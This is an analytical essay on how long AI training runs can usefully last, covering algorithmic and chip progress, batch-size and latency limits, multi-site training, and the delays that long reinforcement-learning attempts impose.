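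Chips also improve in jumps. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If each pace had lasted, the optimal training run would have been more than ten months long at the first pace and less than seven at the second. A developer would try to start just after a new generation arrives, and might reasonably wait a few months for it.

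Emberson and Edelman left out rising budgets because developers can now add new chips during a run. The case from May 2026 shows that budgets still matter somewhat. If training costs rise 3.5x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and the rates for algorithms and chips stay the same, the 2026 equation gives an optimal run length of about six months instead of eight.

The best training run is longer for a company that already owns its chips and won't replace them soon. Waiting wouldn't get it better hardware, so algorithmic progress is the only reason to start later. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, the best length is 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or about 11 months. Under any of these assumptions, the best length is therefore between six and eleven months, as long as algorithms improve by about 3x a year and the developer can't adopt the improvements partway through.

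### Why the limit is years at most

Missing the optimum by a little costs very little. Dividing the compute from a run of length L by the compute from the best possible run gives:

share of the maximum = gL × exp(1 − gL)

A training run half as long as the optimum gets 82% of the maximum effective compute, and one twice as long as the optimum gets 74%. If the optimum is 8 months, a developer therefore loses at most about a quarter of its effective compute with any run from 4 to 16 months. That loss is small when training compute grows fivefold in a year, and a developer might accept it for practical reasons. But a run three times as long as the optimum gets only 41% of the maximum, and one five times as long as the optimum gets 9%.

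The table compares the 2022 case in which only chips improve, at 1.32x a year, with current rates for chips and algorithms together.

| Length of run | Chips only, 2022 rate | Chips and algorithms, current rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 18% | 70% |
| 6 months | 33% | 96% |
| 1 year | 58% | 91% |
| 2 years | 87% | 41% |
| 5 years | 94% | 1% |
| 10 years | 46% | 0.001% |
| 20 years | 6% | practically zero |

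At current rates, a ten-year training run would be almost worthless. If a rival waited nine years and four months before starting an eight-month run, effective compute per dollar would improve about 1.2 million times during the wait. The ten-year run would last 15 times as long as the rival's, but the rival would still finish with about 78,000 times as much effective compute. A forecast of 3x algorithmic progress every year for ten years is unreliable, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If both rates were half as fast, in orders of magnitude a year, the ten-year run would still get only about 1% of the maximum.

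Better chips alone make a much weaker case against a long run. At the 2022 rate, a ten-year run gets almost half the maximum, a shortfall that a determined developer could make up for by doubling its budget. At the latest rate of 1.49x, the optimum with chips alone is 2.5 years, and a ten-year run gets 20% of the maximum. Even that loss is only a factor of five, about as much as training compute currently grows in a year. At the latest rate, progress in chips rules out a 20-year run, which would get less than 1% of the maximum, but it would only discourage a ten-year run. The argument depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which supplies almost three-quarters of the combined growth rate.

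Under the same formula, a ten-year run would be the best choice only if g were 0.1, meaning that chips and algorithms together improved by about 10% a year. For a 20-year run, they would have to improve by about 5% a year. Current progress is about 350% a year, so both would have to almost stop improving. A partial slowdown would lengthen the best run from months to a few years.

### How much better algorithms are worth waiting for

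The best length for a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same capability at different dates and found reductions of between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, though it calls the method quite unreliable. If the compute needed fell 10x a year and chips improved 1.49x a year, the best run would last less than four and a half months.

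*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives higher estimates of algorithmic progress. It tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each score on an index of benchmarks. That amount fell 16x or 60x a year, depending on how the author averaged the results. At those rates, the best training run would last between two and a half and four months. A critic replied that the figures for individual scores varied too much for the method to be reliable. The author's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

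Estimates of this kind are probably too high to use in deciding how long the largest runs should last, because they measure how quickly developers match an existing capability. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy.

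Many improvements also don't require a developer who started early to begin again. Some of the measured progress comes from techniques applied after the initial training, so a developer can use the latest ones regardless of when that training began. Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress may come from better data, which a developer could also add to a run already under way. Better data puts a long run at a disadvantage only to the extent that the run has already used compute on worse data. A new model design may require starting over, because the parameters already trained may not fit it.

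OpenAI's experience with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, suggests that changing methods midway through training is far less efficient than starting again once it's clear what works. OpenAI repeatedly changed the system's design and settings as it trained, which kept it competitive. But when OpenAI trained a new version from scratch with the final design, it needed only 20% as much training to beat the original in 98% of games.

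*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a low estimate of algorithmic progress, about 2.1x a year. Taken alone, that estimate would lengthen the best run only to ten and a half months. But the paper also attributes 88% of the gain, in logarithmic terms, to changes whose benefit depends on scale. These methods help large runs more than small ones, so their measured benefit grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything new. A developer doesn't have to wait for that part of the gain, because training a large model with existing methods already provides it.

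If waiting brought only the other 12%, algorithms would improve by about 9% a year for a developer deciding when to start, and the best run would last about two years. This is an extreme reading, because a developer who started before anyone had invented the methods that work so well at large scale would have missed them. Even on this reading, a ten-year run would get only about a tenth as much effective compute as a two-year run.

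## Whether real training runs follow this reasoning

A developer that reasoned this way would delay its runs to get better chips and methods, and would train on the newest chips available when it started. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023) compares these predictions with past training runs and suggests that most developers do neither. It came out of a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, so its author had help from the people whose model the paper criticises.

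The analysis started with 746 training runs from Epoch AI's databases. Most had no recorded length, and only 95 had enough information for most of the tests. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. The tested limits on run length ranged from 42.6 months, if only chips improved, to 5.4 months, if algorithms also improved and budgets grew. The six-month run exceeded only the strictest limit. This is weak evidence against that limit, because a run half a month longer than the optimum loses less than 1% of its effective compute.

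The author found much less support for the reasoning behind the limits. The average run used chips that were 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Bigger runs did not use newer chips, and those above 1e20 FLOP used chips that were three years old on average. If developers had been weighing longer training against waiting for better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have had worse chips, because they would have started earlier. The author found this relationship only in 2016, which had just four runs.

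Longer runs also got much more compute per dollar, which the author took as a sign that developers were missing an easy gain by stopping early. This is weaker evidence, because the calculation charged the whole price of the chips to a single run, so doubling a run's length doubled its compute per dollar. The theory predicts the same pattern for any run well below the optimal length, as most of these were.

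The author also asked researchers how they chose the length of their training runs. Many didn't answer or said they couldn't disclose this. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, said that chips and algorithms improve too unpredictably to plan around. The author was more than 95% confident that the model doesn't describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85% confident that it would stay inaccurate, but still found its upper limits plausible.

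### The cost of a late release

Sevilla later replied that he still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had. He agreed that developers decide when to stop training on other grounds. As he understands it, they mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later.

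The two views are compatible, because a developer who worries about delay will choose a shorter run than one who wants only the most compute for its money. The developer also loses little by stopping early. At current rates, a three-month run gets 70% of the effective compute of an eight-month run. Effective compute grows about 13x a year, so the industry makes up that difference in less than two months, while the developer releases its model five months sooner. The theoretical limit is therefore a reasonable ceiling on the length of a training run, but a poor forecast of how long a typical run will last.

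The largest runs are probably well below it. Sevilla said that recent large runs lasted 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) reports outside estimates of three to four months for a developer's biggest runs, which fits the three and a half months that GPT-6 Astra would have needed on 100,000 chips. gw also infers that OpenAI completed two successive base models (the models produced by initial training, or pretraining) five to six months apart in 2026. At that pace, a nine-month run would still be unfinished when the next model was ready.

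If the largest runs took three to four months in late 2026, they may also reach their limit later than Epoch AI's central estimate of 2027. If their length grew 1.4x a year, they would reach nine months between spring 2029 and early 2030. Sevilla's own extrapolation from Llama 3, at 30% growth a year, gives nine months by the end of the decade, and the 2023 test gives 6.6 months for 2030. Runs would reach the limit sooner if the outside estimates leave out the stages after pretraining.

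### What developers disclose

These estimates are needed for the largest runs because developers publish so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how open they are about their models. It has 34 items on how a company made its model, including the time needed to build it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3 out of 34 on these items, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. The only item that a large majority of the 13 companies disclosed was who supplied their computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* had estimates of both compute and duration for only 19 of 42 leading language models.

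Records are incomplete even for small research runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict the outcome of training runs, collected 682 logged runs and found a recorded running time for 271 of them. Those 271 runs averaged 13 hours.

Smaller developers and academic groups do publish how long their training runs take. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives durations for the stages of training an open language model. Two other papers give durations for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) covers making reasoning models less wordy, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers training models to write code. The models in these two papers have 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

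| Training | Chips | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *EngGPT2*, pretraining | up to 512 A100s | about 23 days |
| *EngGPT2*, mid-training | 64 A100s | 7 days |
| *Anti-Length Shift*, reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 H800s | about 7 days |
| *Anti-Length Shift*, reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | 64 H800s | about 10 days |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reinforcement learning, 7 billion parameters | 32 H100s | about 19 hours |
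| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | 256 H100s | 16 to 44 hours |

All of this is weak evidence about the leading developers, whose training runs are much larger. EngGPT2's pretraining took 5.5e22 FLOP, about 17,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra's training. The longest of the 256-chip runs used about 11,000 chip-hours, compared with an estimated 246 million for Grok 4. Small developers can, however, exchange time for chips quite freely. The two runs on models with 32 billion parameters used similar numbers of chip-hours, about 15,000 and 11,000, but one took ten days and the other less than two.

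### Jumps, resale, renting and failures

The simple model also assumes that chips improve continuously, when in fact new generations come out every one to two years. A developer planning a three-month run usually can't get better chips by waiting, because the chance of a new generation arriving in any given three months is between one in eight and one in four. This helps explain why the 2023 test found no trade-off between length and chip quality. The gaps between generations don't justify a very long run, since at least one new generation would arrive during a run of three years. They also don't affect algorithmic progress, which is the main reason to limit the length of a run.

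The model also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, but the developer can later use them for experiments, its next model or serving customers, or rent them out. The run's real cost therefore depends on the chip-hours it uses. A run on twice as many chips for half as long costs about the same, and it can start later with better methods.

A developer that could rent unlimited chips would do best to wait until the last possible moment and spend its whole budget at once. Nobody has that many chips to rent, and some steps in training have to follow one another. But Google and OpenAI have already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters, using more chips at once than a single cluster allows. Counting resale and rental value therefore strengthens the case against very long runs. It also means that the best length depends more on how many chips a developer can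 get at one time than on the growth rates in the model.

Failures are a less certain reason to keep training runs short. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, a language model it released in 2022. The team couldn't train for more than a day or two at a stretch on 128 machines, because people had to find and fix so many faults. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses pretraining on 504 GPUs, treats interruptions and restarts as normal. In one of its examples, a data-loading problem stretched start-up to more than eight hours for a model with 102 billion parameters.

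Sevilla and colleagues think that such trouble shortens the optimal run, but this seems wrong for hardware failures. Developers save the model regularly and resume from the last copy, so if a run stops every day and a half and takes three hours to restart, it loses about 8% of its time whether it lasts a month or a year. Adding chips makes failures more frequent, and each failure can stop all the chips, so hardware failures favour longer runs on fewer chips. Mistakes in the training itself are a reason to keep runs short. If nobody notices a bug for months, the developer may have to throw away everything trained since it appeared, and in a longer run there is more time for such a bug to appear and more work to lose.

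### What counts as one run

The six-month run in the 2023 data was probably OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2. OpenAI trained it for 180 days, spread over about ten months because of restarts and changes to the system. Measured in calendar time, the run also exceeded the nine-month limit. But the stricter limits with algorithmic progress are based on the assumption that a developer can't change its methods during a run, and OpenAI kept changing them.

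Waiting to start a training run helps only if the developer gains something they couldn't add to a run already under way. The limit therefore applies to whatever the developer has to commit to at the start, which may be the chips, the methods or the base model.

Chips are the easiest to change. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes a small case in which researchers short of time moved two models to faster H200 chips partway through training runs of 14 and 16 days. According to the EleutherAI members, OpenAI also changed chips midway through training GPT-4, and the run took longer as a result. A model designed for old chips may also not make full use of new ones, which tend to have more memory and to gain most of their speed in low-precision arithmetic. Still, a developer that can move its model can benefit from better hardware without starting again, so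 the limit on such a run comes mainly from its old methods.

### Further training on an old base model

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say where a training run begins and ends. A developer can pretrain a base model once and then give it new rounds of reinforcement learning for a year or more, each with the latest methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model released 11 months later. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it increased the compute for reinforcement learning by a further order of magnitude while developing o3.

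The losses come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published perplexity measurements for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

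That doesn't make those three years one long run. OpenAI pretrained several base models in that time, and it doesn't say which one each product uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses from prices and each model's knowledge cutoff. But if new base models were hardly better than old ones, a developer lost little by continuing to build on an old one. In that case, the limit applied to each round of training separately, and a developer could keep building on the same model for much longer than any one round lasted.

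In 2026, developers that kept an old base model began to fall behind much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate, a developer that kept its base model for one year would fall as far behind as it would have in about seven years at the earlier rate.

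The later rate may not last. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump is a one-time gain, and old base models will go out of date more slowly afterward. The measurements are also limited to 13 models and a small sample of text from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it.

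### If a run can adopt new methods

The argument is hardest to apply to a model that its developer keeps updating after release. The developer can replace the chips, add new data and change the training methods, and may never have to train a new model from scratch. How much this weakens the limit depends on how much of the progress in algorithms the developer can apply to a model already in training.

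Suppose the developer keeps the same chips and algorithms improve 3x a year. Call the continuous growth rate of the improvements that a run can adopt midway a, and the rate for those that require starting again g. The run that achieves the most effective compute by its end then has this length:

best length = ln(1 + a ÷ g) ÷ a

As a falls to zero, this becomes the simple rule of 1/g.

| Share of algorithmic progress that a run can adopt | Best length | Effective compute of a ten-year run, as a share of the maximum |
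| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 months | 0.05% |
| Half | 15 months | 1.6% |
| Three-quarters | 20 months | 14% |
| Nine-tenths | 28 months | 48% |
| All | no limit | practically 100% |

When a run can adopt more of the progress made along the way, its best length rises slowly, but the penalty for exceeding that length shrinks fast. Ten years is still far too long for a run that can adopt half of all progress. If it can adopt nine-tenths, a ten-year run gets nearly half of the maximum, and a developer might accept that to keep a model its customers know.

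*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, gives a rough guide to the real share. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed quality of base model rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So about half of progress didn't require a better base model. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading developers' closed models. The figure also isn't quite the share in the table, since a developer can improve a base model without starting again. But updating a model may not work as well as starting again, since OpenAI Five lost to a version retrained from scratch.

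Even a run that could adopt every improvement would gain little from its early years. If methods improve 3x a year, the last year of a very long run supplies two-thirds of its effective compute, and the last two years supply eight-ninths. Extending a one-year run indefinitely would increase its effective compute by at most half. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary training compute if the developer triples its chips every year. Today's largest runs last three or four months, and extending one indefinitely would give a one-time gain of a factor of three or four in effective compute.

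## How sequential steps limit what can be trained in a given time

If the largest training runs can last only months, a developer who wants more training compute has to use more chips or faster ones. But some of the work in training has to happen in order, however many chips there are. A large language model has about a hundred layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Once the model has predicted the next tokens, the chips go through the layers in reverse to calculate how to change the parameters. Then they update the parameters, and work on the next update starts from the new values.

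Developers can split the work of one update across many chips, but the next update can't start until that one is finished. They can give different chips different text, different layers or different slices of the same layer. The developers of Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, did all three, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. They ran 64 copies of the model on different text, with 8 groups of layers in each copy and 8 slices in each layer, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, developers can also put separate groups of parameters on separate chips.

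### The critical batch size

A developer can train on the same text in fewer updates by increasing the batch size, which is the number of tokens the chips process before each update. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, so each update can change them more. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate enough that more text barely improves it.

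Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. It gives the improvement from one update as a share of the improvement from an infinitely large batch:

share of the maximum = 1 ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update makes half the maximum possible progress. With a batch ten times as large, it makes 91% of the maximum, so the developer uses ten times as much text per update to make 1.8 times as much progress. Even an infinitely large batch would only halve the number of updates needed.

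The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because it takes more examples to detect the errors that remain. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used this to save time by starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. With 43% fewer updates, their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original version.

The limits on scaling depend more on how fast the critical batch size grows from one generation of models to the next. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that it grows with compute, mostly because larger runs use more text. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that it rises as a power of the number of training tokens, and quotes an earlier estimate of 22.91 × tokens^0.47. Epoch AI quotes the same estimate with a coefficient of 17.75. With either coefficient, ten times as much text raises the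 critical batch size about threefold, so the number of updates still has to rise about threefold.

### The shortest possible run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how quickly a developer could finish a run with unlimited chips:

minimum duration = 4 × layers × delay per matrix multiplication × (tokens ÷ batch size)

The last term is the number of updates. The factor of 4 is there because each layer needs two matrix multiplications in a row in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. They used a delay of 9 microseconds because they had measured that an Nvidia A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small, and sending results between chips also takes microseconds.

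Epoch AI considers a model with 120 layers, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Each update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allow at most about 1.8 billion updates, which would process 7e15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2e31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, nobody could train a larger model in three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this "latency wall" at roughly 1e31 FLOP, and stress that their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

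Efficiency falls long before that. More compute in the same three months requires more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but it cuts the data that has to be moved only to a quarter. At 8-bit precision, an H100 multiplying matrices much smaller than about 900 by 900 takes longer to fetch the numbers from memory than to multiply them. Links between chips cause a similar problem. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, a cluster of H100s falls below 80% of the utilisation of a single chip at about 2e28 FLOP. Developers can still do larger training runs by adding chips, but a growing share of the chips' capacity is wasted.

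GPT-6 Astra's training took about 1e27 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest runs will reach 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2e31 in late 2032. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* projects slower growth after 2028, based on the hardware each year's models could run on. It estimates that the largest pretraining runs will use 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031.

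The delays hardly matter today. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 56 trillion tokens. With a batch of 4 million tokens, training would take at least 17 hours, while the actual run took perhaps three and a half months.

### What would move these limits

Better hardware could raise the point at which efficiency falls, but raising it a lot would require two things to improve together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several changes to a cluster of H100s. In their baseline cluster, NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, joins only the eight chips within each machine.

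| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| H100 cluster of 2024 | 2e28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1e29 |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4e29 |
| Both | 5e31 |

They think delays can be cut about tenfold at most without a different kind of technology, and since 2017 delays have improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware. Bandwidth is easier to buy, and specialised connections already on sale in 2024 could raise the efficient limit from 2e28 FLOP, which applies to one common type of cluster, to about 1e30 FLOP. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars, so a developer would probably have run out of money before reaching the network's limit.

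Changes in method could matter more. The latency wall rises with the square of the batch size, because doubling the batch allows training on twice as much text in the same time, and therefore a model twice as big. It rises with the square of the training time for the same reason, and falls with the square of the number of layers.

These calculations use a batch of 4 million tokens, taken from GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, but developers now use much larger batches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised the batch to 94.4 million tokens while training its largest V4 model. DeepSeek trained a later model on 45 trillion tokens with the batch fixed at 100.6 million, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no instability. If nothing else changed, a batch 25 times as large would raise both limits about 600-fold, to roughly 1e31 FLOP for an efficient run and 1e34 for the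 latency wall.

Most of that gain could disappear for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such a model needs text in proportion to all its parameters, including the inactive ones. On that assumption, using one parameter in 30 lowers both limits by a factor of 30 and reduces the 600-fold gain to about 20-fold.

DeepSeek may also have exceeded the critical batch size. For 45 trillion tokens of training, the estimate quoted in *Power Lines* and by Epoch AI puts it at 46 million to 60 million tokens, about half the batch size DeepSeek used. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a similar case, in which developers raised the batch from about 1 million to 25 million tokens over 2 trillion tokens of training, while the same estimate gives a critical size of 11 million to 14 million.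 These developers may have accepted wasting some text to train faster, or the estimate may be too low for modern methods. We can't tell which from a successful run alone, and nobody has published the same run with a smaller batch for comparison.

Epoch AI calculates that even the published estimate raises the efficient limit from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOP. A more aggressive estimate from DeepSeek's early work would raise it to 3e33, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, but little research shows how much this would reduce quality. Training on less text would cut the number of updates too, but the model would be worse for the same compute. Many developers do the opposite and train smaller models on more text, which lowers the limits.

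### Training spread across the United States

Developers may want to spread a training run over distant sites because no single site has enough electricity. Distance adds delay, but the sites need to communicate only once per update, instead of at every layer, if each has a full copy of the model.

In a study of how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI imagined data centres across the United States connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and combining the results of one update takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each update, the model could train on about 1.4e16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6e31 FLOP.

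This is higher than the limit for a single site because Epoch AI assumed a batch 15 times as large and a run more than three times as long, which together more than offset each update taking about 25 times as long. The batch size was a guess based on rumours about GPT-4, but DeepSeek's published figures now exceed it. With a batch of 100 million tokens, the same network would allow about 1.7e32 FLOP.

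Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Before every update, the sites have to exchange proposed changes to all the parameters. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, this would take about five seconds through a single switch that carries 51.2 trillion bits a second. Only about 5 million updates would fit into 300 days, which limits the run to 3e28 FLOP. That is still about 30 times what GPT-6 Astra used. Epoch AI estimated a limit of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP with 8 to 32 switches on each link and the faster switches it expected by 2030. Laying more fibre is ordinary engineering and costs little compared with the chips.

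Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a more specific plan, with 23 sites beside existing gas power plants and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It found that a 10-gigawatt training run on this network would be technically feasible.

Developers can also let the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates before the sites average their changes. Averaging every 100 updates requires about a hundredth as many exchanges. The copies drift apart in the meantime, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that averaging them loses some quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of a newer version, in which researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 billion bits a second. They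 used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and matched its quality on standard language benchmarks. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for the largest models, because the test model was over 200 times smaller than one that would suit GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

### Learning from long tasks

The delay in reinforcement learning differs in length because it includes the time the model takes to attempt a task. If an attempt takes a day, the developer has to wait a day for the score. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't make any single attempt finish sooner.

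If every update waits for a new attempt, the minimum duration is the number of updates multiplied by the length of an attempt.

| Time per attempt | Time for 1,000 updates | Successive attempts in three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 83 days | about 1,100 |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | about 90 |
| 1 week | 19 years | 13 |

These are hours of the AI's time, which can be much less than a person would need. Nesov assumes that the largest models write about 60 to 80 tokens a second, or 5 million to 7 million tokens in a day of uninterrupted writing. An attempt can also take a long time because the model has to wait for a program to run or an experiment to finish.

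Slow attempts already delay reinforcement learning. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that attempts typically take up more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, and that adding chips barely speeds up the slowest ones. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale systems still wait for a whole group of attempts to finish before updating the model, which leaves many chips idle.

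### Updating the model without waiting

In asynchronous training, some chips keep making attempts while others update the model with whatever attempts have finished. Updates no longer wait for every attempt to finish, but the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. In PipelineRL, the system used in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the chips making attempts receive new parameters partway through an attempt, so its later parts come from a newer version of the model.

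Old attempts are less useful because they show what the earlier model would do. Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to attempts that the current model is more likely to make than the earlier model was. But an attempt's weight is the product of the weights for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each token, an attempt of 1,000 tokens gets about 21,000 times the normal weight. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such large weights make the updates noisier.

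The most encouraging evidence comes from maths problems. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) made 4,096 updates in every test and varied how often the model produced new attempts. Two rounds of attempts, one every 2,048 updates, gave about the same results as eight rounds, one every 512. A single round gave worse results. If this carried over to tasks that take a day, eight rounds would take about a week, whereas waiting for a new attempt before each of the 4,096 updates would take 11 years.

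Other experiments found much less tolerance for training on older attempts. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per round rose from 4 to 16. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that training on older attempts collapsed early unless the developers added two stabilising techniques. So the number of updates a developer can get from one round depends heavily on the method.

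In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of training, called evolution strategies. This method makes small random changes to a model's parameters, scores each altered version and moves the model towards the versions that did best. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, accuracy fell only slightly even when every score came from an out-of-date model. But a shopping task is far shorter than a day of work, and the method needs a great many attempts.

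The longer an attempt at a task takes, the more times the model is updated before the attempt ends. If a model changes every hour, a one-week attempt is 168 updates old when it finishes. Developers often discard attempts that are too far out of date, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that this can remove a disproportionate number of the harder problems. Asynchronous training keeps the chips busy during a week-long attempt, but the model still can't learn from the outcome until the attempt ends. In a three-month run, it can build on the results of earlier week-long attempts at most 12 times.

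### Shorter subtasks and faster attempts

A developer can avoid some of the waiting by scoring parts of a task, such as the functions in a coding project, which a program can test separately. For work without such natural checkpoints, the developer can train a critic, a model that estimates from an unfinished attempt how well it will turn out. Learning from those estimates instead of the final result is known as bootstrapping. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk on training agents for extended tasks, covers both techniques. But a model trained this way learns to get high estimates from the critic, so it also learns the critic's mistakes. A plan that looks good after an hour may fail on the sixth day, and the critic can learn to recognise such plans only from attempts that ran that long.

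Faster chips shorten each attempt. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and Nesov calculates that Nvidia's GB300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its entire memory, while the newer Rubin takes 13. If a model filled the same share of memory on both chips, text that takes the GB300 a day to write would take Rubin about nine hours. But Nesov expects developers to use much of the improvement for larger models, leaving less of it for speed.

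Faster simulation helps when the model spends most of its time waiting for its environment to respond. If a one-day attempt consists of two hours of writing and 22 hours of simulated events, running the simulation ten times faster cuts the attempt to about four hours. The gain depends on whether the simulation is accurate, and a developer can't speed up a real customer's reply or the growth of a real cell culture this way.

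### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress so far

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised an early form of this problem in *Questions about the Future of AI*, where he imagined a model working for two hours before anyone could score it. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he extended the wait to days and asked why AI progress had still been fast. Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* (2026), gave three possible reasons. Developers may have become much better at using their chips, partly by fixing bugs that had wasted a lot of compute. People may be unable to tell whether progress has slowed, because it's hard to judge a model that is about as clever as they are. Models may also have improved through traits such as persistence or familiarity with their tools, which take little extra compute to train.

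Goedecke was answering a question about compute per score, which is different from the waiting time. The compute needed is certainly large. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Developers can meet that need with more chips or better software, but neither shortens a one-week wait. Goedecke's point about persistence does bear on the waiting time. If models fail at long tasks mainly because they give up, developers may be able to teach persistence on tasks of an hour or two.

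A simpler explanation is that most attempts have been too short for the wait to matter. If each attempt takes two hours and every update waits for its attempts to finish, a thousand updates take 83 days, about as long as today's largest runs. The wait becomes a serious obstacle only when attempts last most of a day and the developer can't reuse them.

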